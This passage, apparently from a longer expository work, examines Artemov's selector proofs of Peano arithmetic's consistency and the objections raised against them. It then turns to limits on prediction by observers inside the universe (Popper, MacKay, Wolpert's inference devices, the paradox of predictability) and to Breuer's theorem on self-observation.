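Suppose a program lists those axioms while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it adds an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent. If the conjecture were false, stage ω would then prove its own consistency, and by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 has an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent, so it proves the conjecture. But if the conjecture is false, both stages are inconsistent, so we would have to know that the conjecture is true before we could trust the system that proves it.

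In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that some progressions prove every true sentence of arithmetic when each stage adds a reflection principle instead of a weaker consistency statement. The difficulty is again describing the stages correctly, and no program can pick out the right descriptions in general.

### Systems too weak for Gödel's argument

Starting in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard built consistent systems that prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as their basic operations, and they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument needs larger and larger numbers to encode longer proofs, and these systems cannot prove that such numbers always exist.

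The proof of consistency in many of Willard's systems is one line long, because one axiom states that the whole system, including that axiom, is consistent. The proof gives no reason to believe this axiom, since it only repeats it. Adding an axiom like this to PA would make PA inconsistent. Willard showed that his weaker systems remain consistent with it, but he had to reason from outside them to do so.

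### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency without extra assumptions or a change of system. In his view, Hilbert wanted an operation that shows any given derivation to be free of contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds, rather than a proof of Con(PA).

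Let C(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Artemov treats consistency as the endless list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, which he calls the *consistency schema*. A *selector proof* of this list consists of a procedure and a proof about it. The procedure, called the *selector* and written s, takes any number n and outputs the code of a proof of C(n) in PA. The other part is an ordinary finite proof in PA of the following sentence:

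> For every x, s(x) is the code of a proof in PA of C(x).

Artemov points out that mathematicians already argue this way without naming it. No single sentence of PA states that X and ¬¬X are equivalent for every formula X, because that would require a truth predicate, which PA lacks. Instead, a textbook gives a method for proving the equivalence for any given X, and it is easy to verify that the method always works.

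In a simple example, the system PA_ω can prove, for each of its own proofs, that the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some finite stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of PA_ω. But PA_ω cannot prove the single sentence Con(PA_ω), which covers all of its proofs at once.

Artemov's selector for PA adapts the argument that true axioms cannot lead to a false conclusion. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences at once, but for each number n it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to n, where complexity counts the alternations between nested "for all" and "there is". A proof has finitely many lines, so some n is large enough for all of them. Given a proof, the selector finds such an n and writes out an argument in PA that every line is true in this limited sense, that 0 = 1 is not, and that 0 = 1 is therefore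 not one of the lines. Andrzej Mostowski used limited truth definitions in 1952 to show that PA proves the consistency of each finite subset of its axioms.

### Why the selector does not give Con(PA)

PA proves that C(x) has a proof for every x, but Con(PA) is the statement that C(x) is true for every x. The step from "has a proof" to "is true" is a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem prevents PA from taking it in general.

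PA can take this step for one number at a time. For any particular number m, PA proves "if m is the code of a proof of P, then P". It can check whether m codes such a proof. If so, PA proves P by repeating that proof, and if not, the "if" part is false. Gödel noted this in a 1938 lecture, unpublished until 1995. PA can therefore derive C(0), C(1), and every other particular instance from the selector. These instances were already theorems of PA, so selector proofs of this kind do not make PA stronger.

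*Non-standard models*, which satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra elements, show why the general step fails. In one such model, M, an extra element c meets the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1, so Con(PA) is false in M. Since PA verifies the selector, M also contains an element s(c) that meets the definition of a proof that c is *not* a proof of 0 = 1.

This does not make M contradictory. In M, PA counts as inconsistent, so a statement can have a "proof" there and still be false. All the real instances C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on are true in M, but Con(PA) is false there because of c.

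*Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) uses an observation by Gadsby to specify which selector proofs the second theorem rules out. For each finite part of its axioms, PA can prove that any statement about all numbers that follows from that part is true. If PA could also prove that all the outputs of s used only one fixed finite part, it could conclude that C(x) is true for every x, which would prove Con(PA). So PA cannot prove that the outputs of a selector for its consistency stay within a fixed finite set of axioms. Artemov's own selector meets this condition because more complicated proofs require more of PA's induction axioms.

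### A selector that works for inconsistent theories

Grobner gives a much simpler selector. Let T be any theory, such as PA or ZF, with a modest amount of arithmetic and a mechanical test for its axioms. Given a number x, the selector first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

1. If x does not, the procedure writes out the check as a proof in T that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
2. If x does, the procedure takes that proof of 0 = 1 and adds a few lines deriving the statement that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so this is also a valid proof in T.

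T proves that one of the two cases always applies and that the output is always a valid proof. Grobner therefore concludes that every such theory has a selector proof of its own consistency schema.

The construction does not require T to be consistent. Suppose T is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. The one-line proof "0 = 1" has some code k. Given k, the selector outputs a valid proof in T that k does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The proved statement is false, but T still verifies that the selector works for every number. So a verified selector for a theory's consistency schema is no evidence that the theory is consistent.

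The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck had raised this objection on a mailing list for logicians in April 2019, using the statement that for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A small part of PA proves this about every T that contains Robinson arithmetic, including PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that he had discussed this statement only as a contrast to his real proposal. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's own proof was an informal proof of the same statement. Heck's statement requires only that a proof exist for each n, whereas a selector produces the proof, but Grobner's construction shows that the objection still applies despite this difference.

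Gadsby gives a general test. If F is a mechanically checkable property of numbers, T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has F". For one direction, suppose that T is consistent and proves F(x). Then F(x) is true, because if it were false, T could also prove its negation by direct calculation, which would make T inconsistent. For the other direction, suppose that if T is consistent, then every number has F. If F(x) is true, T can prove it by direct calculation. If F(x) is false, T is inconsistent and so proves everything, including F(x).

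Now let F be the property of not coding a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The test is then whether T proves "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves.

PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any theory that contains it, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019. By Gadsby's test, such a proof would require PA to prove that if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second theorem. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some slightly stronger theories, such as PA with a weakened consistency statement called *slow consistency*.

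Grobner also notes that the mathematical core of the selector result is older than Artemov's work. In 1986 Pavel Pudlák studied statements of the form "no proof of a contradiction has length at most m" and showed that theories such as PA and ZF can prove them with proofs whose length grows only polynomially with m. To prove C(n), one can choose an m at least as large as the length of the proof coded by n and use Pudlák's proof for that m. His result also bounds the length of the proofs, which a bare selector does not, since checking every possible proof of length m separately would take exponentially long.

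### Artemov's reply

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, answers the objection that a proof of T's consistency within T would be worthless because an inconsistent T proves everything. He argues that the objection misreads Hilbert. Proving T's consistency "within T" means proving it by methods that T can formalise, and this has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument, made up of meaningful statements, that T is consistent. Artemov calls this part *contentual* and says that it fails if T is inconsistent. The second is the formal version in T, which only serves to check that the argument used no assumption from outside T.

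He adds that the selector and its verification form a single finite certificate that people can check by hand or with an independent proof checker. Previously, anyone who trusted T's consistency had to trust an infinite collection of derivations.

Artemov rejects the two-case selector on the same grounds. He had described it himself in 2024, and he agrees that it proves the consistency schema. But if n did code a contradiction, the procedure would use that contradiction to produce what he calls a "fake proof" that n did not. Its outputs are therefore not genuine arguments that n codes no contradiction. Artemov replies to the complaint that this relies on informal judgement by saying that the usual reading of Gödel does too. PA proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense, and logicians set this aside because they judge that Rosser's formula does not express consistency.

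The comparison with Rosser is partly fair, but with selectors we must judge each procedure separately, even when PA verifies them equally well. In Rosser's case we judge what a sentence means, and once we have agreed on a sentence, any proof of it from premises we accept is enough.

The rest of the reply is less convincing, because the formal part of Artemov's own selector also works for inconsistent theories. His 2024 paper extends the construction to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and no step requires T to be consistent. If T is PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, the selector turns the one-line proof "0 = 1" into a proof in T that 0 = 1 does not occur in that line. The case for consistency therefore depends on the contentual argument. That argument is good if T's axioms are true, but someone who believed an inconsistent theory without noticing the contradiction could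 follow the same steps and find nothing wrong.

The certificate has a similar weakness. It is a fixed finite text that would pass the same check even if PA were inconsistent. It shows that s always outputs a proof in PA, but we still have to trust what PA proves. Artemov grants that the value of such a proof depends on how far we already trust T. He claims that we need not trust anything *beyond* T, whereas in the Turing and Feferman progressions what we must trust keeps growing. That is correct, but it does not help someone who doubts T.

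### What the dispute is about

By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. PA does verify selectors for its consistency schema. Both results are undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether verifying these selectors should be called "a proof of PA's consistency in PA".

Artemov's main argument for the name is that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA (Artemov 2025, *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*). The "for every x" in Con(PA) covers the extra elements in models such as M, whereas real proofs have only ordinary numbers as codes. As evidence, he notes that adding the whole schema to PA yields no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) does.

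Heck (2019), in *Forward*, objects that this confuses meaning with provability. Models with elements beyond the natural numbers help determine whether PA can prove a sentence, but the sentence is about the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Heck compares it with the Paris–Harrington theorem, a combinatorial result that is true but unprovable in PA, and so false in some models of PA. Hardly anyone would conclude that the usual formal version of the theorem fails to express it.

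Heck seems to be right. If false instances among extra elements disqualified a formula, we could not use PA's language to state any true general claim that PA fails to prove. A result in Artemov's paper also makes his position harder to maintain. He expresses "every sentence in the consistency schema is true" as a single sentence of PA, and he shows that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA). The schema is weaker than Con(PA) only when taken as a list of separate statements, and PA cannot prove that the whole list is true.

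One can still call a selector proof a consistency proof, as long as one adds that inconsistent theories have them too. Even then, selector proofs do not achieve Hilbert's main goal of justifying theories of the infinite by more elementary means. ZF proves Con(PA), so the limit found by Kurahashi and Sinclaire prevents PA from giving a selector proof that ZF is consistent. Artemov accepts that Hilbert's goal remains out of reach.

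## Can an observer inside the universe predict everything in it?

Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove. Someone who forecasts the weather or an election is not trying to prove theorems of arithmetic, so limits on prediction need separate arguments.

Most of those arguments start from an intellect that Laplace described in 1814, which could calculate everything and for which "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called it *Laplace's demon*. The demon illustrates *determinism*, the doctrine that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. In that passage, Laplace does not say whether the demon is part of the universe. If it is, it also has to predict its own calculations and announcements.

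### Popper and MacKay

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a predictor inside even a classical universe could not completely predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his papers. Two are that a physical predictor cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself. In the third, which borrows from Gödel, a computer is asked today whether it will be able to establish tomorrow that the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that because the computer cannot decide tomorrow's question of consistency, it cannot decide today's question about its future behaviour either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the computer to print an error message whenever it meets such a mathematical question, which would make its response easy to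 predict.

According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper went further and concluded that the whole universe is indeterministic. That does not follow, because the laws of physics may fix what a computer will do tomorrow even if the computer cannot work it out today.

Donald MacKay, a brain scientist, developed a different argument from 1960 onwards. Suppose that Ann's brain works as mechanically as a clock, and that scientists calculate from its present state, without disturbing it, that she will order tea. If they tell her, the news changes her brain, so it is no longer in the state they calculated from. MacKay concluded that Ann's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not Ann heard and believed it. Truth does not seem to require this,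 since the announcement is one of the causes of what Ann does.

A simpler objection is that the news changes Ann's brain but may not change her order. The scientists could work out in advance what she would do after hearing "tea", and if she would still order tea, they can safely tell her. Wolpert makes a similar point against an earlier claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of a person's learning it. Engineers routinely allow for such effects in adaptive control theory, which deals with systems that adjust to the effects of their own actions. MacKay showed that an announcement can spoil a prediction, but an impossibility proof needs a case in which *every* possible answer is wrong.

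### Wolpert's inference devices

In Wolpert's model of an inference device, there is such a case for every predictor. The model starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. Each history u covers all of space and time and obeys the laws of physics. A history settles every fact about the universe, so any variable, such as the weather in London at noon, is a function of u.

The device is part of the universe, so the history also settles everything about the device. Wolpert keeps only two functions:

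- the *setup function* X(u) gives the way someone has prepared the device, including its program, its data and the question put to it;
- the *conclusion function* Y(u) gives the device's final answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Now let Γ(u) be a variable with at least two possible values. The device *weakly infers* Γ if the following is true:

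> For every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is the value γ?", someone can prepare the device so that its answer is certain to be correct. The definition does not mention time, so it covers a camera that observes the present and an archive that records the past, as well as a computer that predicts the future.

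A universe with only four possible histories can show how this works. In the first two, someone asks the device whether it will be cloudy at noon, and in the other two, whether it will be clear.

| History | Question put to the device | Sky at noon | Device's answer | Correct answer to "Is the device's answer 'no'?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Cloudy? | cloudy | yes | no |
| b | Cloudy? | clear | no | yes |
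| c | Clear? | clear | yes | no |
| d | Clear? | cloudy | no | yes |

This device weakly infers the state of the sky. Its answers to "Cloudy?" are correct in histories a and b, and its answers to "Clear?" are correct in c and d.

But the device does not weakly infer its own answer. To do that, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is the device's answer 'no'?" The correct answers, shown in the last column, differ from the device's answers in every row. Adding histories in which someone asks the device this question would not help, because the answers would differ in those rows too.

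The general proof takes Γ to be Y, the device's own answer. If the device weakly inferred Y, there would be a setup x such that, in every history with that setup, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Y(u) is "no". No history can meet this condition, so every device has at least one variable that it does not weakly infer. The last column of the table serves the same purpose as the flipped diagonal in the proof of the halting theorem.

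Laplace's claim was about the world rather than the device predicting it, but Wolpert shows how to turn a question about the device's own answer into one about the future of the universe. Suppose the device answers at 11 o'clock, and let H be the set of states the universe could reach by noon, under the laws of physics, if that answer is "yes". The device is asked, at any time before 11, whether the universe will be *outside* H at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong. (This assumes that the laws never turn two different states into the same one, which is true of classical mechanics.) The device would give the wrong answer even if it had the correct one stored in its memory.

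### What the theorem does not assume

The proof uses only the functions X and Y, so the limit does not depend on chaos, quantum theory or bounded computing power. It also holds however long the device takes, even if it answers after the event. Wolpert therefore concludes that no general-purpose instrument for observing or recording can be infallible either.

Laplace might try to get round the theorem by building a second demon to answer the question the first cannot answer correctly, then a third, with an overseer to send each question to the right demon. Wolpert replies that the whole team, including the overseer, is one device with one final answer, so the theorem applies to it too. The question the team cannot answer correctly is about its own final answer.

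Wolpert next proves that two devices cannot weakly infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, which means that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose two distinguishable forecasters, Bob and Alice, could weakly infer each other. Bob could correctly answer "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?", so he would have a setup that guarantees that his answer matches hers. Alice could correctly answer "Is Bob's answer 'no'?", so she would have a setup that guarantees that her answer is the opposite of his. Since they are distinguishable, some history includes both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and different.

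The condition matters because if a single switch always gives Bob and Alice the same question about each other, they can both be right every time. They give the same answer when the question is "Is the other's answer 'yes'?" and opposite answers when it is "Is the other's answer 'no'?"

*Strong inference* is more demanding. One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the second device, the first can force the second into that setup and correctly answer either question about its conclusion. Wolpert compares this with a universal computer, which can reproduce what any other computer does with any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, the second device would have a setup s in which its answer is always the opposite of the first's. But the first would also have a setup that forces the second into s and makes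 their answers the same, a contradiction.

Wolpert's theorem rules out two devices that each strongly infer *all* the others. He sums this up as the claim that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. Read literally, that claim is too strong, because he also proves that strong inference can run in chains, with one device strongly inferring a second that strongly infers a third.

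### Is the result trivial?

Wolpert calls the proofs of his theorems about Laplace's demon "almost trivial" and thinks the theorems are interesting for what they imply. Some of these implications are weaker than they first appear.

Under Wolpert's theorem, each device has a question it cannot answer, but another device may be able to answer it. Wolpert proves that for any single variable, some device weakly infers it, including the variable that the device in our table cannot infer. The halting theorem, by contrast, identifies one problem that no program solves.

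This reassurance is also limited, because a "device" in the model is any pair of functions of the right kind, so the proof that one exists does not show that anybody could build it. The definition of weak inference also sets a low standard. In one of Wolpert's examples, a certain setup occurs in only one possible history, and in that history the device's answer happens to be right. This counts as a success, although the device may have calculated nothing. The low standard makes the impossibility theorem more impressive, because devices fail to meet even that, but it makes the existence theorem less impressive.

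The device must also answer "yes" or "no". When Wolpert applies the model to a human predictor, he includes only histories in which the person gives an answer and believes it. Someone asked "Will your answer to this be 'no'?" can see that both answers would be wrong and refuse to give one, but the model leaves out histories in which this happens. So the theorem does not show that there is some fact about the future that the person cannot know.

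This theorem shows that a demon inside the universe could not correctly answer every yes-or-no question about the future, even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. But it does not rule out a demon that is right about everything except its own answers and their effects, which would still give Laplace most of what he wanted. Wolpert grants that the limit is often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions. The theorem about two devices has a wider reach, because it limits what a device can predict about other devices' conclusions, which its user may well have reason to care about.

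### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

A forecast is *self-defeating* if publishing it makes it false and *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes it true. In the 1950s some social scientists feared that such effects made correct public forecasts impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon answered this fear with the argument about continuous responses from the earlier example of the drivers.

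An election shows how a forecaster might find the right figure. Suppose that a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, she loses a quarter of a point, because some of her supporters decide that she is safe and vote for someone else. If the forecast is p, her share of the vote is

> V(p) = 60 − ¼(p − 50).

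If the pollster publishes 60, the candidate will win only 57.5 per cent, so the forecast will be wrong. Publishing 57.5 is also wrong, because she then wins about 58.1 per cent. The forecast is correct when V(p) = p, which gives p = 58. If the pollster publishes 58, the candidate loses 2 points and wins exactly 58 per cent.

The pollster does need to know how voters respond to forecasts, which is hard to measure. The response also has tiny jumps, since nobody casts a fraction of a vote, but the resulting error is negligible in a large electorate.

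When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one answer can be correct. If depositors in a sound bank believe whatever an influential analyst predicts, the analyst will be right whether the prediction is a run or no run. The analyst's success is then due to influence rather than insight. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes the extreme case, in which someone asks a predictor whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", and either answer will be correct.

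Her main example is a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Any electronics hobbyist could build such a *counterpredictive device*. If red is 0 and green is 1, the box responds to a prediction P by flashing 1 − P. A correct prediction would therefore have to satisfy P = 1 − P, but the only solution is ½, which corresponds to neither light.

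Announcing a 50 per cent chance of green does not solve the predictor's problem. Someone could build the box to flash green whenever the announced chance of green is below 50 per cent and red otherwise. The box's response then has the same kind of jump as the drivers' response, and the best the predictor can do is vary its announcements so that they are right on average over many trials, as Perdomo proposes.

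Rummens and Cuypers write the general condition for a correct public prediction as P = f(P), where f gives the outcome as a function of the prediction. They regard cases with a solution as exceptional, but this seems wrong. With two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, there are only four functions f. The outcome is always 0, always 1, the same as the prediction, or the opposite of it. Only the last has no solution. The share of functions with no solution rises with the number of outcomes, but it never exceeds about 37 per cent. This counts mathematical functions, not real situations, but it suggests that a correct prediction is often possible even when the prediction affects the outcome.

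However, a predictor of *everything* has to find a solution in every such case at once. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly describes a person's whole life, including the days the person reads the book. Such a book is possible only if the person still does what each page predicts after reading it. It can't exist if even one person with access to it is determined to defy its predictions.

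### The paradox of predictability

The box raises a puzzle about determinism. If the laws and the present state of the universe fix which light will flash, it seems Laplace's demon could work out which one. But if the demon has to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong. Philosophers have discussed this *paradox of predictability* since Michael Scriven published a version in 1965.

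Some early replies assumed that a fast enough predictor could revise its prediction after the box had settled on a response. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by requiring the predictor to print its prediction at a fixed time before the box acts. The predictor still fails, even though they also give it perfect data and unlimited memory and computing power.

Their explanation distinguishes *external* from *embedded* predictability. Let P be the prediction that a machine inside the universe prints, and A the action of the box. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial state fix both P and A. An observer outside the universe can calculate both and write down a prediction of A that affects neither. An embedded predictor's only prediction is P, so it succeeds only if P = A, and nothing guarantees that the two will match.

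Like the forecaster with the sealed note, the embedded predictor may still be able to compute what will happen. If it is built to print 0 whenever it can find no correct prediction, it can compute that the box will do 1, but printing 1 would make the box do 0. On this account, the future is fully determined, but no machine inside the universe can give the box a correct prediction of what it will do.

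Ismael agrees that determinism survives, but she denies it implies that something inside the universe could have the demon's knowledge. In a Newtonian universe, a list of past events, however long, does not fix the future unless one adds that nothing else exists, because something missing from the list could always interfere. Collecting more facts can never establish that nothing else exists. Relativity makes the problem worse, because being certain of what will happen here in a year requires knowing what is happening now everywhere within a light-year, and light from the most distant of those places takes the whole year to arrive. So no observer ever has all the information needed to fix an event early enough to feed a prediction of it into the box.

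Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that this is more than the paradox requires. They compare the paradox to a person's claim to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs tomorrow morning, but also that hearing this will make you choose something else. One can see that the claim is incoherent without any physics. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, likewise holds that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that one cannot predict an outcome while acting to disprove the prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues instead that the paradox is more serious than philosophers have realised and that existing solutions are inadequate.

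Garrett and Joaquin seem right about the box. Even a predictor with complete information would fail against it, so the point about light is not needed to explain the failure. But it does answer the separate question of whether an observer could ever collect the data Laplace gave his demon. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, that answer depends on the laws of physics.

Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, now puts more weight on what she calls *interference*, where measuring or predicting something affects it. Letting air out of a tyre while measuring its pressure is one example. An obstacle that blocks your view, by contrast, only leaves you ignorant of a fact that is there to be known. An election forecast that changes how people vote is also interference, because the outcome is not settled independently of the forecast. She infers that for anyone inside the universe the future is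 open, and that this is more than a gap in their knowledge. Zhu objects that she wrongly infers an unstable fact from an unstable appearance. The objection has force if the universe is deterministic, because its initial state then fixes both the forecast and the vote that depends on it.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers disputes the distinction that Rummens and Cuypers make between observers inside and outside the universe. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's work on the halting problem, and that being outside the universe does not help an observer avoid it. If an outside observer uses some method of calculation to predict what the box will do, one can build a box that uses the same method to work out the prediction and then does the opposite, even if the observer never reveals the prediction. Rummens replied in 2024 that this is a formal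 construction with little bearing on physical agents.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on deadlines. Suppose the universe runs in steps, like a computer program, and an outside observer wants to know which light will flash at noon. The observer can run the same program as far as noon and look. The box cannot use this method against the observer, because it would have to work through every step up to noon, including the steps of its own calculation, before noon arrived. At noon it will still be calculating, and the observer will have correctly predicted whatever it does then. If the observer uses a quicker method that the box can complete in time, the box can defeat it. If the question has no deadline, such as whether the box will *ever* flash green, Turing's argument also applies to observers outside the universe, as long as they are limited to what a computer can do.

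## Can an observer know or simulate the whole of which it is a part?

An observer inside a system faces limits on describing its present state as well as on predicting its future. Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, proved in 1995 that no observer can tell apart all the possible present states of a system that contains the observer. A program can obtain a complete copy of its own text, a result from computer science that Wolpert has used to argue that a computer could simulate the entire universe around it, itself included. The two results appear to conflict but are compatible, mainly because they concern different times.

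### Breuer's theorem

The *state* of a system is everything that is physically true of it at one moment. Breuer's theorem follows from three assumptions:

1. The observer is part of the whole, so the state of the whole settles the state of the observer.
2. Whatever the observer knows at a given moment depends only on the observer's own state at that moment, such as the contents of a brain or a notebook.
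3. At least two possible states of the whole differ only outside the observer.

The proof uses two states of the kind described in the third assumption. The observer's own state is the same in both, so by the second assumption its knowledge is also the same. The observer therefore cannot tell which of the two is the actual one.

Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, describes this with two maps. The *restriction map* takes each state of the whole to a state of the observer. The *inference map* takes the observer's state back to all the states of the whole compatible with it. Because the restriction map takes several states of the whole to the same observer state, the inference map gives a set of possible states rather than a single one.

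Suppose a world consists of three bits, A, B and C, and the observer consists of A and B. The world has eight possible states, written in the order ABC, and the observer has four.

| Observer's state (AB) | Compatible states of the world (ABC) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 |

An observer in state 00 cannot tell whether the world is in state 000 or 001.

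Suppose the observer measures C by copying it into B, which starts at 0. The world is then in one of the states 000, 011, 100 and 111, each of which corresponds to a different state of the observer. If the observer can take for granted that the copying has just happened, it can infer the state of the whole world from its own state, and so has complete knowledge of the present. For example, if it is in state 01, the world is in state 011.

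This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only an observer that can distinguish *all* the states of the whole. The other four states, in which B and C differ, are still possible in general. If C flips just after the copying, the world changes from 011 to 010, but the observer stays in state 01 and still takes the world to be in state 011. The observer can distinguish at most four of the eight states, and does so by relying on something that rules out the other four. If the laws of nature forced C to equal B at all times, the third assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply, but then nothing outside the observer could change by itself.

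Breuer's limit is one of principle, and more memory does not remove it. An observer with infinitely many bits might have room for a full copy of everything else in the world. But if the rest of the world can change while the observer stays the same, the observer cannot distinguish states in which the copy is accurate from states in which it is out of date.

The limit applies differently to the past. After the copying, B is a record of what C was, and that record remains correct whatever C does next. Gonda and colleagues study this difference in a model of classical particles, asking separately what an observer can learn about an object's state before the two interact, about its state afterwards, and about both at once. In general, the observer can learn less about the later state. A measurement that would give the same result if repeated has to provide information about both states, which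 can restrict it more than having to provide information about either one alone. With such repeatable measurements, some limit remains even for an observer whose record is its own complete physical state.

The model also shows that a record has a meaning only for an observer that already has information about the interaction that produced it and about the possible starting states of its apparatus. The two-bit observer, for example, needed B to be 0 before the copying, and no process in the model can make the starting state of an apparatus more definite than it already was.

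### Quantum systems and outside observers

The proof compares possible states at a single moment and does not depend on how states change, so the theorem holds whether or not those changes involve chance. It also assumes very little about what a state is. In classical physics, states can be positions and speeds. In quantum physics, the counterpart for one part of a system is its *reduced state*, which gives the probability of each possible result of any measurement on that part alone.

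Quantum physics makes the observer's position worse. Suppose that a particle's spin can be up or down, and that the observer has a one-bit record of it. Two possible joint states of the particle and the record are

> (up, "up") + (down, "down")
>
> (up, "up") − (down, "down")

where the plus and minus signs indicate two different ways of combining, or *superposing*, the same two alternatives. In both states, a check of the record alone finds "up" half of the time and "down" the other half, and the same is true of a check of the particle. The reduced states of the two parts are therefore the same in both cases. In the three-bit world, a list of the states of all the parts would at least have described the whole, but here even such a list would leave out the difference between plus and minus.

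An outside observer can find that difference by measuring both the particle and the record in a suitable "sideways" direction and comparing the results, which always agree in the first state and always disagree in the second. Such correlations are called *EPR correlations*, after a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. Breuer derives as a corollary that an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system.

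Likewise, an observer outside the three-bit world with at least three blank bits of its own can read A, B and C and distinguish all eight states. So the theorem does not imply that some facts about the three bits are hidden from everyone. But the observer and the three bits then form a larger whole, and the observer cannot distinguish all of that whole's states.

Breuer went on to ask, in *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel*, whether self-reference lies behind both Gödel's theorem and the quantum measurement problem. The problem is that quantum theory's basic equation turns a superposition of the measured particle into a superposition of the particle and the apparatus together, yet anyone who looks at the apparatus sees one definite result. According to *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018), Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara had already considered in 1977 how self-reference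 matters to this problem.

Breuer's theorem shows why an observer could not find out from inside whether it was part of such a superposition, but it does not explain why the observer sees a single result. Mayburov claims to derive both the randomness of the results and their standard quantum probabilities from the observer's position inside the system. However, the derivation assumes most of what needed explaining, namely that the observer must register either "up" or "down", with no undefined outcome.

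### A question about oneself

Breuer's theorem is mostly about the world outside the observer. It applies only if something in that outside world can vary, and its assumptions allow the two-bit observer to know its own two bits. A diagonal argument gives a different limit, which would apply even to an observer with nothing outside it.

Suppose an observer examines a system to decide whether it has a certain property, then answers "yes" or "no". The answer depends on the system's state and on the observer's state, which includes how the observer has set itself up for the test. An observer in state m observes the property *perfectly* if its answer is correct for every state the system could be in.

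Now let the observer examine itself, or an exact duplicate of itself. Consider this property, which we can call D:

> An observer in this state answers "no" when it examines itself.

Suppose an observer in some state m could observe D perfectly. When it examined itself, it would answer "yes" exactly if m has D. But m has D exactly if the observer answers "no". So the observer cannot observe D perfectly in any state.

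*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) gives a general scheme for arguments of this kind. It works whenever some operation changes every possible answer into a different one, as swapping "yes" and "no" does. Svozil compares trying to measure a physical state without disturbing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair. For a small observer, counting gives the same result. A two-bit observer has four states, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible yes-or-no properties of these states. Each state can be set up to test at most one property perfectly, so at least twelve remain that the observer cannot observe perfectly.

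Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, applies a diagonal argument to the question of whether an observer observes some other property perfectly. The observer has to make an observation to find out whether its observations are reliable. Aerts argues that it cannot make this observation perfectly, and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

One step in Aerts's proof is doubtful. He supposes that an observer can reverse its answers, so that if one of its states tests for reliability, another tests for *un*reliability. He then treats the state that tests for unreliability as if it were unreliable, although his preceding proof concludes that all of the observer's states are reliable in the relevant respect. The general conclusion still follows directly from the property D, provided that D counts as a testable property. But D is made up for the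 purpose, and the more striking claim, that an observer cannot check the reliability of its own observations, would need a better argument.

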